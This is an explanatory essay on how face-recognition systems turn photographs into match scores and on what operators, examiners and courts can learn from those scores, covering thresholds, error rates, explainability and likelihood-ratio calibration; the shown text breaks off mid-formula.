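# Explaining Face-Recognition Matches to the People Who Must Check Them

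## How does a face-matching system reach a result?

Face recognition is the use of software to estimate whether images of faces show the same person. It is used to unlock phones, check travellers against their passports and help police identify people in camera images. Research on it goes back to the 1960s, and the computer scientist Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system in 1973. In border control and policing, the result usually goes to an operator, such as a border officer, forensic examiner or detective, who decides what to do with it. The operator is also expected to catch the system's mistakes. It is not obvious what operators need to understand to do this, but it depends partly on how the system gets from a photograph to a "match".

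### From photograph to embedding

The software first finds the face in the image, a step called detection. It then rotates, scales and crops the image so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in about the same place every time, which is called alignment. The resulting crop is small. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) reports that the inputs to research systems shrank from 256 pixels square to 112, so an operator looking at a sharp passport photograph may well see more detail than the system used.

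The crop then goes into a deep neural network, a program with tens of millions of adjustable values that developers tune on example photographs. The network produces a list of numbers, often 512, called an embedding. The system uses this embedding instead of the picture in every later step.

Developers usually train such a network by making it identify the people in photographs. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) studied a network trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. After training, its developers removed the last layer, which sorted images into those 58,020 identities, and used the layer before it as the embedding. Popular training methods also make the task harder. One of them, ArcFace, measures the angle θ between an image's embedding and a reference direction for the correct person, then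 calculates the network's error as though the angle were θ + m, where m is a fixed margin. To reduce that error, the network has to place embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people further apart. It learns to do this without being told which parts of a face to look at, and the grouping also works for people who were not in the training set.

### From two embeddings to a "match"

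You can picture an embedding as an arrow. Two photographs of the same person should give arrows that point in nearly the same direction. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions.

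Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512. The probe image, the photograph of the person whose identity is in question, gives (2, 1, 2). The passport photograph gives (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each arrow has length 3, since 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the square root of 9 is 3. The cosine similarity is therefore 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or about 0.89.

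That number is the match score, and the system reports a match only if the score reaches a threshold that someone has set. The toy system reports a match at a threshold of 0.85 but not at 0.90, though the faces, the network and the score are the same. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a slide presentation from the US standards institute NIST, treats the threshold as a policy that the system's owner sets. Commercial products also use their own score scales. In Grother's example, two recent algorithms compared the same two photographs of John Lennon, and one returned 6803.72 while the other returned 0.4118. Both results were strong matches, and neither score is a probability.

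At any threshold, the system can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. A better algorithm can reduce both errors, but an owner who has already bought one can only reduce one error by increasing the other. Owners often want very few false matches. Apple, for example, claims a false match rate of about one in a million for the face lock on its phones.

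### Why the numbers have no names

Early systems measured facial features that have names. In the 1960s, Woody Bledsoe's group had a person mark points on each photograph, and a computer used them to calculate 20 distances, including the width of the mouth. An operator could in principle have checked the list to see which distances agreed between two photographs.

The numbers in an embedding are not individual measurements of features such as nose width, and the toy example shows why. Rotating both arrows by the same amount about the third axis turns (2, 1, 2) into (0.4, 2.2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) into (−0.4, 2.8, 1). The products still add up to 8 and both lengths are still 3, so the score is still 0.89. Yet the numbers in first position, which were identical before, now have opposite signs. Training rewards suitable angles between arrows, and rotating all the arrows together doesn't change those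 angles. Training therefore doesn't push the network toward the one version, out of infinitely many, in which each number would mean something to a human reader. As Parde and colleagues put it, "any orthogonal basis is as good as any other."

They also tested what the individual numbers in a real embedding represent, using photographs of 3,531 people. When they kept only 16 of the 512 numbers, picked at random, the network still told people apart with an accuracy of 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two random numbers were enough for 0.72. It made no difference which numbers they kept, which would be unlikely if one number described the nose and another the chin. The embedding also contained information about sex and head angle, spread thinly across the numbers. Sex accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in a typical number, but predictions of sex from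 all 512 together were correct 91 percent of the time. Any meaning lies in directions, which are particular blends of all the numbers. The study covered one network and did not test nose width specifically, but the argument from rotation applies to any feature.

Researchers have since become much better at finding directions that have names. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few dozen features from a dictionary of 8,192. They then used a model that links pictures with text to find which features go with phrases such as "bald person". When they moved an embedding along the baldness feature and turned the result back into a picture, the face lost hair. This worked for all four recognition networks they tried.

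Does this open the box for an operator? Not yet, I think most engineers would agree, and the same experiments give a reason.

Even a strong push along the most disruptive of the 8,192 features raised the false non-match rate by at most half a percentage point. No single feature, named or not, decided many matches. The photographs were easy and the threshold was lenient (one false match in a hundred), so close calls may be more easily changed. Still, a system can encode baldness or eyeglasses in a readable form without relying on either to decide a match. Kim and colleagues call the features in modern embeddings "highly discriminative but opaque". Both properties arise because training favors whatever best separates people, whether or not a person can interpret it.

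### One comparison or a whole gallery

In a one-to-one comparison, the system checks a face against a single claimed identity, such as the photograph in a passport. In a one-to-many search, it compares the probe image with every face in a database, called the gallery, and ranks the results. Both use the same embeddings and scoring, but the risk of error differs between them.

If a system falsely matches one pair of strangers in a million, a stranger with someone else's passport has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. If the same system searches a gallery of 180,000 faces for a person who is not in it, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^180,000, or about 16 percent, assuming for simplicity that its comparisons are independent. With a gallery of 12 million, a size that NIST uses in some of its tests, a false match is almost certain at the same threshold.

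Evaluators therefore count errors per search. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested an algorithm meant for police searches, using 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches for an absent person that returned somebody |
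|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2010 | 100% | 5% |
| 2343 | 100% | 1% |
| 3052 to 3981 | 100% | 0% |
| 6660 | 98% | 0% |
| 7727 | 95% | 0% |

In the middle of the table the algorithm makes no mistakes, but the 401 volunteers had posed for photographs that were in focus and showed the whole face. The laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit. It also left a pair of identical twins out of its count of false matches. Their photographs scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person normally do.

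Many investigative searches use no threshold. The system returns the best-scoring faces, however low their scores, so the list is never empty. If the person is not in the gallery, every face on the list belongs to someone else.

### What the operator sees

Border officers get the simplest display. The *1-to-1 Facial Comparison Project Quick Reference Card* (2017), from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), tells the officer to photograph the traveller, look at the results on the screen, and either press "Done" if the photos match or refer the traveller for a second inspection. However, a plain "match" may not show that the system searched a set of photos to find it. According to Davies's slides on contactless travel, CBP builds small galleries from the passenger lists that airlines send it and matches arriving travellers against those. At airport security checkpoints, the officer sees the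 match result on a mobile device and, if there is no match, returns to the ordinary identity check.

Forensic examiners, and police officers who do similar work, see a candidate list, which shows the probe image and the highest-scoring gallery faces in order. Grother gives an example with eight candidates whose scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates for searches after a crime, which more than one officer typically reviews. For searches from a handheld device in the street, it assumed up to six candidates, with the officer who took the photograph deciding alone. The reviewer has to pick out the right face or reject them all, and people often misjudge unfamiliar faces.

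A detective may see none of this. Someone else has run the search and chosen a candidate, and the detective receives a lead consisting of a name, perhaps with two photographs side by side. Grother describes a case based on the product of Clearview AI, a US company that sells face search to police. The search returns nothing with the threshold at 45. The user lowers it to 42 and gets two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8, each for a human to compare and then investigate using other information about the case. A detective who receives one of them won't know that the first search returned nothing unless the person who ran it tells them.

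A live system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a gallery that police draw up for the occasion, and alerts the operator to a possible match. The watchlist for one London deployment that the BBC visited held 16,000 names. BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says* includes a picture of an officer's phone during a test, with the watchlist photograph on the left and the camera image on the right. Under the procedure in *Police use of facial recognition*, a UK government guide, the officer compares the two and decides whether they match. All this happens while the person is still walking down the street. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes one alert, which went to an officer in a control van in Victoria. Local officers approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go.

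## What would it mean for an operator to understand a match?

People who want face recognition to be "explainable" don't all want the same thing. An operator might have four questions about a match, and answering one may not help much with the others.

Suppose a shop camera films a thief from above, and the best frame is blurred. A police analyst brightens the frame, searches a gallery of a million custody photographs and gets eight candidates. The top candidate scores 0.71 and the next 0.69. A detective has to decide whether to pursue the top candidate.

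| What the detective might ask | A possible answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this pair score 0.71? | The area around the eyes raised the score most. | Whether many strangers have eyes this similar |
| When is the system reliable? | In tests on frames this blurred, the top candidate was the right person 59 times in 100. | Whether this is one of the 59 |
| What visible evidence supports the match? | Both images show a notch in the left ear. | Whether the notch affected the score at all |
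| How did the result come about? | An analyst brightened the frame and searched a million photographs with no threshold. | Whether the top candidate is the thief |

How the result was produced affects how much the operator can rely on the other answers. The search had no threshold, so it would have returned a list even if the thief were not in the gallery. In a gallery of a million people, many may share a general likeness to the thief, so it is weak evidence. A notched ear is stronger evidence because fewer people have one. The test results may not apply if someone has brightened the frame.

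### NIST's four principles

NIST has tried to define what a good explanation from an AI system would look like. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these principles for any system that is meant to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output, or for the process behind it.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
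- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle is easy to satisfy, because it sets no standard of quality. In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, an earlier version written for face and voice recognition, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) count even a confidence score alone as an explanation, so the detective's score of 0.71 would qualify.

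Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on who needs it. Phillips and Przybocki describe four people who might need an explanation of the same face match. A police officer dealing with a crime in progress needs only enough to decide whether to bring someone in for questioning. A detective building a case needs enough to support an arrest. A jury needs an account, in lay terms, of how the system performs in similar and different situations. A convicted person preparing an appeal may want every detail. These people need different kinds of information as well as different amounts, since the jury's explanation is about reliability and the appellant's is about one result. Giving the officer so little is realistic, but the officer also has the least time to notice a mistake.

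An explanation can be accurate even when the match is wrong, as long as it describes how the system came to pick the wrong person. Phillips and Przybocki also warn about explanations that are plausible but false. In their example, a system labels an object a car because it resembles a car in the training data, but the explanation cites the object's size and four wheels, which a reader would have no reason to doubt. Phillips and colleagues point out that in face recognition, an inaccurate account of which parts of the face were useful could lead an examiner to the wrong decision.

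Under the knowledge limits principle, the operator would sometimes get no match. Phillips and Przybocki write that a system designed for faces seen from the front should not compare two faces turned to the side, and should alert the operator instead. For the shop frame, the most useful output might be a message that the image is too poor to search. As of 2021, Phillips and colleagues found little work on building or testing the ability to detect such cases.

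The principles cover only what a system reports about itself, which leaves out some of what the detective might ask. The notched ear falls outside them unless the system reports it. Phillips and colleagues include a system's design and data in its "process", but not how people use it once it is in service. An explanation could therefore meet all four principles without mentioning that the analyst had brightened the frame.

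### What researchers mean by explaining a match

Most computer scientists who work on explainable face recognition are after the reasons behind a score. They disagree about what those reasons should distinguish.

Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, define the task as explaining why a probe image matched one person and not another. This requires three images: the probe, a "mate" (another picture of the same person) and a "nonmate" (a picture of someone else). A good explanation marks the regions of the probe that make it both more like the mate and less like the nonmate. They chose three images because earlier work had found that the eye area and nose dominate the similarity between almost any two faces, and an operator learns little from being told for every match that the eyes and nose mattered.

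The shop search shows the difference. Suppose that covering the eyes in the probe image lowers both of the top scores by 0.20, from 0.71 and 0.69 to 0.51 and 0.49. Covering the eyebrows instead brings both scores to 0.68. The eyes contribute far more to the top candidate's score, but the eyebrows are what put that candidate ahead. Williford and colleagues want an explanation that marks the eyebrows. (They work with distances between embeddings instead of match scores, but the idea is the same.)

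Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, object that a system compares two images at a time, so a third plays no part in the decision. They add that the regions where the probe most resembles the mate may not be those where it least resembles the nonmate, so a single map can't always show both. They still used three images, but explained each pair separately and then asked why one pair was the better match.

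A year later, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, dropped the third image from one-to-one comparisons. They ask which regions the system treated as similar when it reports a match, and which it treated as dissimilar when it reports a non-match. For one-to-many searches, they ask for a separate map for each top candidate (they used the top five), showing where that face resembles the probe.

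Lu and colleagues have the better definition for a passport check, where there is no rival candidate. It works less well for a ranked list, because five separate maps might all mark the eyes, as they would in the shop search, and the detective still wouldn't know why one candidate came first. But the three-image definition also has a problem outside the laboratory, because nobody there knows which candidate is the mate, or whether the list contains one. If the thief isn't in the gallery, the explanation will show, perhaps accurately, why one innocent person outranked another.

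In *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable* (2018), Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues test how reliable an algorithm is. They start with people whom it recognizes without error, degrade their photographs step by step, and record how often it still finds the right person. The resulting curve shows where recognition breaks down. They borrowed the approach from psychologists, who test human face memory with progressively degraded pictures. When the image is a blurred frame from a shop's camera, a curve like this may be more useful to an operator than a map of facial regions.

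When Apple launched its face lock in 2017, the phone failed to unlock on stage. Observers suspected the dark stage and the harsh spotlight on the presenter, while Apple blamed too many earlier attempts by other people. A record of those attempts might have settled the argument, which a map of the presenter's face couldn't have done.

How researchers draw the maps and test them is a separate subject, and so is whether the maps are true to the system.

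### How a forensic examiner explains a match

Forensic examiners explain matches without referring to the face-recognition system. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a group of practitioners that writes guidelines, recommends morphological analysis, in which the examiner compares facial features one at a time. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed standard from a US forensic science organization, recommends the same method and describes it in four steps.

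In the first step, analysis, the examiner decides whether an image is good enough to compare. The examiner might reject the shop frame at this step. In the comparison step, the examiner notes similarities and differences between the features of the two faces. The standards body ASTM publishes a list of features for this purpose. *E3149-18* (2018) divides a face into components, such as the ear, then into characteristics of each component, such as the ear lobe, and then into finer details of those characteristics. It also includes scars, marks and tattoos. In the evaluation step, the examiner weighs these details and forms an opinion. In the verification step, another examiner reviews that opinion or repeats the analysis. OSAC says that verification should happen in examinations for court but rarely happens in quick checks such as those at a border.

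OSAC also says examiners shouldn't rely on types such as "Roman nose", because different observers apply them differently. It says they shouldn't measure distances between points on the face, as Bledsoe's group did in the 1960s, because the results are inconsistent and can mislead. It doesn't recognize an overall impression of likeness as a method.

In the report on the shop search, the examiner might write that the left ear has a notch in the same place in both images, that the hairlines match, and that the nose is too blurred to compare. The examiner then has to judge how probable these observations would be if the images showed the same person, and how probable if they showed different people, and usually gives the conclusion in words.

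But there is good reason to doubt that this account reflects how the examiner decided. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgements and found that people misreport which facial features they use to identify someone. In other experiments, people gave reasons for choices they had never made. Putting a judgement into words can also interfere with it, particularly when long practice has made it automatic. Searston and Chin (2019), in *The Legal and Scientific Challenge of Black Box Expertise*, conclude that the expert's mind is a black box to the expert as well as to the court. An examiner could see a likeness at a glance and then work down the list collecting features that agree with it.

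OSAC's own guide reports that "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognize faces, are as accurate as trained examiners, so high accuracy doesn't seem to require the list. That doesn't show that examiners invent their reasons. The research on misreported features is about people in general, and working through a written list may keep an examiner's judgment closer to the stated reasons than an ordinary viewer's.

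The examiner's account is useful even if it doesn't reflect how the examiner reached the decision. Anyone with the two photographs can check whether the ear has a notch, and an expert for the defense can point out a difference that the examiner left out. But a heat map meant to show why the system produced its score is evidence only if it reflects what drove that score.

### Is testing enough?

Some forensic scientists think that nobody needs an explanation of a single result if the system has passed the right tests. Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022) argue this most bluntly in *The opacity myth*. They build forensic systems for comparing voices and fired cartridge cases, so they have a stake in the answer. They think a judge or jury needs to know only whether someone has tested the system under conditions sufficiently like those of the case, and whether it did well enough. They say that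 the opaque part of forensic science is human judgement, which examiners seldom test in this way. Given the research on how people explain their decisions, that criticism is fair.

Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, make a similar argument about face comparison. They argue that an expert can reasonably trust a reliable face-matching system without understanding how it works, just as people reasonably trust a weather forecast without understanding the meteorology. But they don't think accuracy is enough. They cite a 2016 study whose algorithm sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 percent accuracy. Its developers could even have explained its results by pointing to the curve of the nose or the distance between the eyes, but they had no scientific theory linking faces to crime. Durán and colleagues argue that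 face comparison is different because faces do carry information about identity, and trained practitioners apply and interpret the methods.

Others want reasons as well as test results. Swofford and Champod (2022), in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, interviewed 15 people from the US justice system and universities about algorithms in court. One interviewee called an error rate the minimum and was suspicious of going further without reasons, because "ultimately the law depends on reason, not on assumptions". Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, argue that lawyers and judges can't detect errors in a system's data or understand its output unless they can follow how it works. Richard Webster and colleagues complain more narrowly that summary statistics don't show why an algorithm accepted a particular impostor.

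Invented numbers help show how much of this is a real disagreement. Say a police force follows up 1,000 leads from face searches and later learns that 50 named the wrong person. Sharp images produced 900 of the leads, and 9 of those were wrong. Blurred images produced the other 100, and 41 of those were wrong. The overall error rate is 5 percent, but the rate for blurred images like the shop frame is 41 percent. Morrison and colleagues would agree that the detective needs the second figure, since they ask for tests under the conditions of the case.

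Such tests are hard to obtain, though. Durán and colleagues say it is difficult to know which characteristics of an image matter and then to find enough images that share them. The National Physical Laboratory's near-perfect results came from sharp, posed photographs, so a detective with a blurred frame can't assume the same accuracy.

The critics are right that even the correct figure doesn't tell the detective whether this lead is one of the 41. But an explanation helps only if wrong matches have different explanations from right ones, and sometimes they do. Durán and colleagues mention a well-known model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An accurate heat map of that model would have marked the snow and revealed the flaw. Similarly, a map that marked a collar or a shadow should make the detective suspicious. It is much less clear how a map could help with a stranger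 whose eyes look like the thief's, since it would mark the eyes whether or not the match was correct. Large galleries contain many such people, and to rule one out the detective needs something else, such as the ear or an alibi.

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist of the pair, disputes that people must choose between accuracy and understanding. As Phillips and colleagues summarize her position, people should use a black box for high-stakes decisions only with proof that no interpretable model is equally accurate. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is one whose calculation a person can follow. It needs no separate explanation that might misdescribe it. Garrett and Rudin apply this position to criminal justice, including face recognition, and say the government should have to justify any exception.

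Garrett and Rudin cite a 2016 case in which a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its DNA software. Problems with the software's accuracy came to light, and the office later stopped using it. The case is a strong argument against secrecy but a weaker one against complexity. According to Durán and colleagues, statisticians know what every parameter in this kind of DNA model stands for. Garrett and Rudin use "black box" both for systems that are too complicated to follow and for systems whose owners hide how they work. Morrison and colleagues praise methods whose data and software other practitioners can share. Neither side offers much support for a secret face matcher that no outsider can test.

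It is still unclear whether Rudin's argument holds for faces. Rule lists work best when each input already means something, such as a person's age or number of arrests, but a photograph is a grid of pixels. Researchers have built face networks with more readable parts, but Lu and colleagues call them impractical for systems already in service because they need special training. They would also have to compete with very accurate black boxes. Kim and colleagues report that the best systems miss the right person in only 0.13 percent of searches when matching border photographs against a gallery of 12.4 million. They still list explainable systems among the field's unsolved problems.

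An interpretable matcher would make some mistakes easier to find, especially those caused by a shadow or a collar. It wouldn't prevent false matches between lookalikes. If two strangers have the same brows and ear lobes, a model that compared them feature by feature would correctly report that those features agree.

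## What does a match score say, and what does it leave out?

If a match score is a cosine similarity, a score of 0.93 means that the embeddings of the two photographs point in directions about 22 degrees apart. It does not mean there is a 93 percent chance that the photographs show the same person. Estimating the probability of a match requires knowing how often pairs that close show the same person, which depends on the system, the photographs, and how many strangers were in the search.

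### One score on four systems

The two scores for the John Lennon photographs were on very different scales, and other systems use many more. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a National Academies report for the US government, lists scales from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100, from 0 to 19,000, from 2 to 3 and from 0.6 to 0.9, and warns against reading any score as a "percentage match". Two systems with the same scale may still spread their scores differently. Some developers push nearly all pairs of different people to one end of the scale and nearly all true matches to the other, while others let the scores vary smoothly, and no standard governs either the scale or the spread.

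Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, ran several systems on the same 200,000 pairs of photographs. In half of the pairs, both photographs showed the same person. For each system, they calculated the threshold for a false match rate of 0.1 percent, meaning that 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people is wrongly accepted as a match. Here is whether scores of 0.25 and 0.93 would pass each threshold.

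| System | Threshold | A score of 0.25 | A score of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 0.19 | Match | Match |
| MagFace | 0.27 | No match | Match |
| Gemma | 0.87 | No match | Match |
| Qwen | 0.95 | No match | No match |

AdaFace and MagFace are face-recognition networks that produce embeddings. Their thresholds are low because the embeddings of two strangers usually point in nearly unrelated directions, which gives a score near 0, so even a score of 0.19 is unusual for strangers. Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose vision-language models that the researchers asked to rate the similarity of two faces from 0 to 1. Their ratings mostly come in steps of 0.05. Qwen's exact threshold was 0.9508, so a pair rated 0.95 falls just below it.

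These thresholds also depend on the chosen false match rate. When Estrada-Real and colleagues allowed one false match in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, Gemma's threshold rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and the share of true matches it missed rose from 7 percent to 21 percent.

### How many of the matches are right?

The same score from the same system can be good evidence in one setting and poor evidence in another. Nearly everyone at a passport gate is the person in the passport. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor and the gate lets one impostor in 100 through, about one traveller in 100,000 is falsely matched, so almost every match is right even though the system is mediocre.

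In a search, nearly every comparison is between images of two different people. Suppose a police force searches a gallery of one million people, with the threshold set for a false match rate of one in a million. Each search then produces about one false match on average. Suppose also that the person the police want is in the gallery half the time, and that the system finds that person in 95 percent of those searches. The average search then produces 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 correct matches. Of the 1.475 total matches per search, about 32 percent are correct.

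If the force loosens the threshold to one false match in 100,000 comparisons, each search produces ten false matches on average. The correct share falls to 0.475 ÷ 10.475, or about 4.5 percent. The share falls further if the police are less often looking for someone who is in the gallery:

| False match rate | Correct share if the person is in the gallery half the time | Correct share if the person is there one time in ten |
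|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 83% | 49% |
| 1 in a million | 32% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.5% | 0.9% |

These figures assume that the gallery holds one photograph of each person and that the system reports everyone who reaches the threshold. They also assume that the false match rate from the developer's tests holds for this probe image and this gallery, which is doubtful if the image is blurred. They keep the 95 percent fixed, although a looser threshold would find a few more of the right people. Even if the system found every one of them, the 4.5 percent would only rise to 4.8. Finally, they assume that the system compares the probe image with each gallery face separately. NIST says that most search algorithms do this but that a significant minority don't, and for those only tests of real searches will give the error rates.

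An operator who sees only the top match does better, because the right person usually outranks the strangers. If that always happened, and if the comparisons were independent, about 59 percent of top matches would be correct at a false match rate of one in a million. At one in 100,000, the figure would be about 47.5 percent, the share of searches in which the system finds the right person, because in the rest a stranger would almost always reach the threshold and take the top place.

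### Somebody always comes first

A search without a threshold always returns a list, so somebody always comes first, even if nobody in the gallery is a close match. NIST (2019) calls a search "investigation" when the threshold is zero and "identification" when it is higher. First place in an investigation means only that everyone else in the gallery scored lower.

The top-ranked stranger also looks more like the wanted person as the gallery grows. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, searched for men in galleries of police booking photographs after removing the men's own pictures, so the top match was always the wrong man. His score averaged 0.181 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.249 in one of 5,000 and 0.406 in one of 24,000. If the best match among 500 strangers usually scores below 0.2, a score of 0.4 must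 be rare for two men picked at random, yet it was ordinary for the best match among 24,000.

The experiment involved only eight wanted men, so the difference between the two smaller galleries could be chance. The direction is as expected, though, and police galleries are often far larger than 24,000 images.

The right threshold for accepting a match depends on image quality. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, used AdaFace to search for people who were in a gallery and people who were not, and looked for the threshold that gave equal error rates for the two groups. It ranged from 0.519 for some searches with sharp photographs down to 0.296 for some with faces shrunk to 14 pixels square, and image quality accounted for nearly all of the change. When they fixed the threshold at 0.495, which suited the sharp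 photographs, the system accepted fewer than 2 percent of the people who were in the gallery when it searched with the worst images. A lower threshold accepts more of those people, but also more people who are not in the gallery. Even with the best threshold for each set of the worst images, only 63 to 72 percent of the decisions were right.

Pangelinan and colleagues suggest ignoring the score and comparing the results of several networks. They trained ten copies of AdaFace from different starting points and accepted a search result only if all ten ranked the same person first. When the wanted person was in the gallery and the ten agreed, they were right at least 97 percent of the time, even with the worst images. But with those images, they agreed for only 28 to 46 percent of the wanted people who were in the gallery. With sharp photographs of people who were not in the gallery, all ten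 still ranked the same wrong person first in about 6 to 8 percent of searches. A larger gallery would contain more lookalikes and might raise that rate.

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes another approach, which uses the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs when a gallery has several of each person. If the candidate is the right person, those photographs should rank high too, whereas a stranger may resemble the probe image in only one photograph.

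### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists have a better way to express how much a score is worth. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the score is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = probability of this score if the images show the same person ÷ probability of this score if they show different people

A ratio above 1 favors the explanation that the images show the same person, a ratio below 1 favors the explanation that they show different people, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

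To find the ratio, a laboratory needs many pairs of photographs for which it already knows whether both show the same person. In the shop thief example, the top candidate scored 0.71. Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 pairs that show the same person and 10 million that show different people. If 200 of the same-person pairs (2 percent) and 20 of the different-person pairs (0.0002 percent) score between 0.70 and 0.72, the likelihood ratio is 2 divided by 0.0002, or 10,000. Converting scores into ratios this way is called calibration.

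Counting pairs stops working at high scores, where a laboratory may have no different-person pairs at all and would have to divide by zero. Laboratories often fit a smooth curve instead. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, uses logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the ratio a straight-line function of the score:

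log₁₀(likelihood ratio) = a + b × score

The known pairs determine a and b. If a were −10.2 and b were 20, a score of 0.71 would give −10.2 + 14.2 = 4, so the ratio would be 10⁴, or 10,000. A score of 0.61 would give a ratio of 100. Geradts also caps the ratios so that the line doesn't produce enormous values where too few pairs support them.

A likelihood ratio of 10,000 still doesn't mean that the candidate is 10,000 times more likely to be the thief than not. That depends on the odds before anyone looked at the score, which statisticians call the prior odds. The rule is to multiply:

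odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

Suppose the thief could be any adult in a city, and the prior odds that it is this candidate are 1 to 100,000. If the score is 10,000 times more likely for a true match than for two strangers, multiplying the prior odds by 10,000 gives odds of 1 to 10. The probability that the candidate is the thief is then 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, so the candidate is still probably innocent.

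Suppose that other evidence, such as phone records that put the candidate near the shop, had already raised the odds to 1 to 100. The same score would then raise them to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent. The detective has to get that other evidence from outside the search. The candidate's top rank in the gallery doesn't count, because it is based on the same score.

### When the calibration photographs don't fit the case

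Geradts says that a likelihood ratio should hold for the case at hand, not just on average. This is difficult to achieve because a laboratory rarely has thousands of surveillance pictures of people whose identities it knows. Geradts therefore generated 4,991 artificial people and made passport photographs, everyday scenes, degraded camera stills and video frames of each. Eight recognition systems, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use, then compared the images.

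Cllr is a common penalty for grading likelihood ratios. It is 0 for perfect ratios and 1 for a system that always returns a ratio of 1, which gives no evidence either way. The commercial system's penalty was 0.115 on clear everyday scenes and 0.127 on degraded stills, but 0.347 on video. A single calibration for everyone also made the ratios too high for some demographic groups and too low for others.

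Geradts then tested a calibration from the artificial stills on real surveillance pictures of 130 people. After a standard adjustment to the scores, it did almost as well as a calibration made from those same real pictures, with a penalty of 0.020 against 0.018. Without the adjustment, the penalty was 0.13 and the ratios were too cautious. A variant of the adjustment made the ratios not cautious enough, giving 4 to 7 percent of different-person pairs a ratio above 1, compared with 0.5 percent before. Geradts chose the successful combination after comparing several and says it needs confirming on other real pictures. A court that hears only the final ratio could not tell which version produced it.

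Including image quality in the calibration helps. On video, this cut the penalty for one version of AdaFace from 0.44 to 0.26. An earlier study, *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation in automated forensic facial image comparison* (2022), compared three types of calibration on public collections of photographs. The two that accounted for image quality or facial features did better than the one that used only the score.

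Some difficult images never reach the calibration because the system finds no face in them. With its default settings, the commercial system in Geradts's tests missed the face in 22 percent of the images, mostly small faces from surveillance stills and video. A laboratory that ignored those failures would be testing the system on the easier pictures and could report better results than it should.

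Researchers also disagree about which different-person pairs to count. A laboratory can calibrate scores with the suspect's own photographs or use a generic calibration built from photographs of other people. The review *Automated face recognition in forensic science* (2020) calls the generic kind harder to defend in court because its results aren't specific to the suspect. *Biometric score calibration for forensic face recognition*, a University of Twente thesis, compared two kinds of likelihood ratio for face, voice and fingerprint systems. They often differed significantly, so the thesis concludes that examiners need to state explicitly what training data they used and which two explanations they are comparing.

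A generic ratio also doesn't account for how common a face is. Suppose two pairs of photographs both score 0.71, but one pair shows an ordinary face and the other an unusual one. A stranger is more likely to resemble the ordinary face, so the first match is weaker evidence. A calibration based only on the score gives both pairs the same ratio. *Improving the evidential value of low quality face images with aggregation* criticizes current score-based methods for leaving this out.

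### A confidence score that is meant to be a probability

Could the system just show the operator a probability? Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, propose a separate confidence score for one-to-one comparisons. They work with the distance between two embeddings, d, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. They sort many labelled pairs into 400 narrow ranges of distance and calculate what share of the pairs in each range show the same person. The share is close to 1 for the smallest distances and close to 0 for the largest. They then fit an S-shaped curve to it:

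c(d) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(d − d₀))) + b

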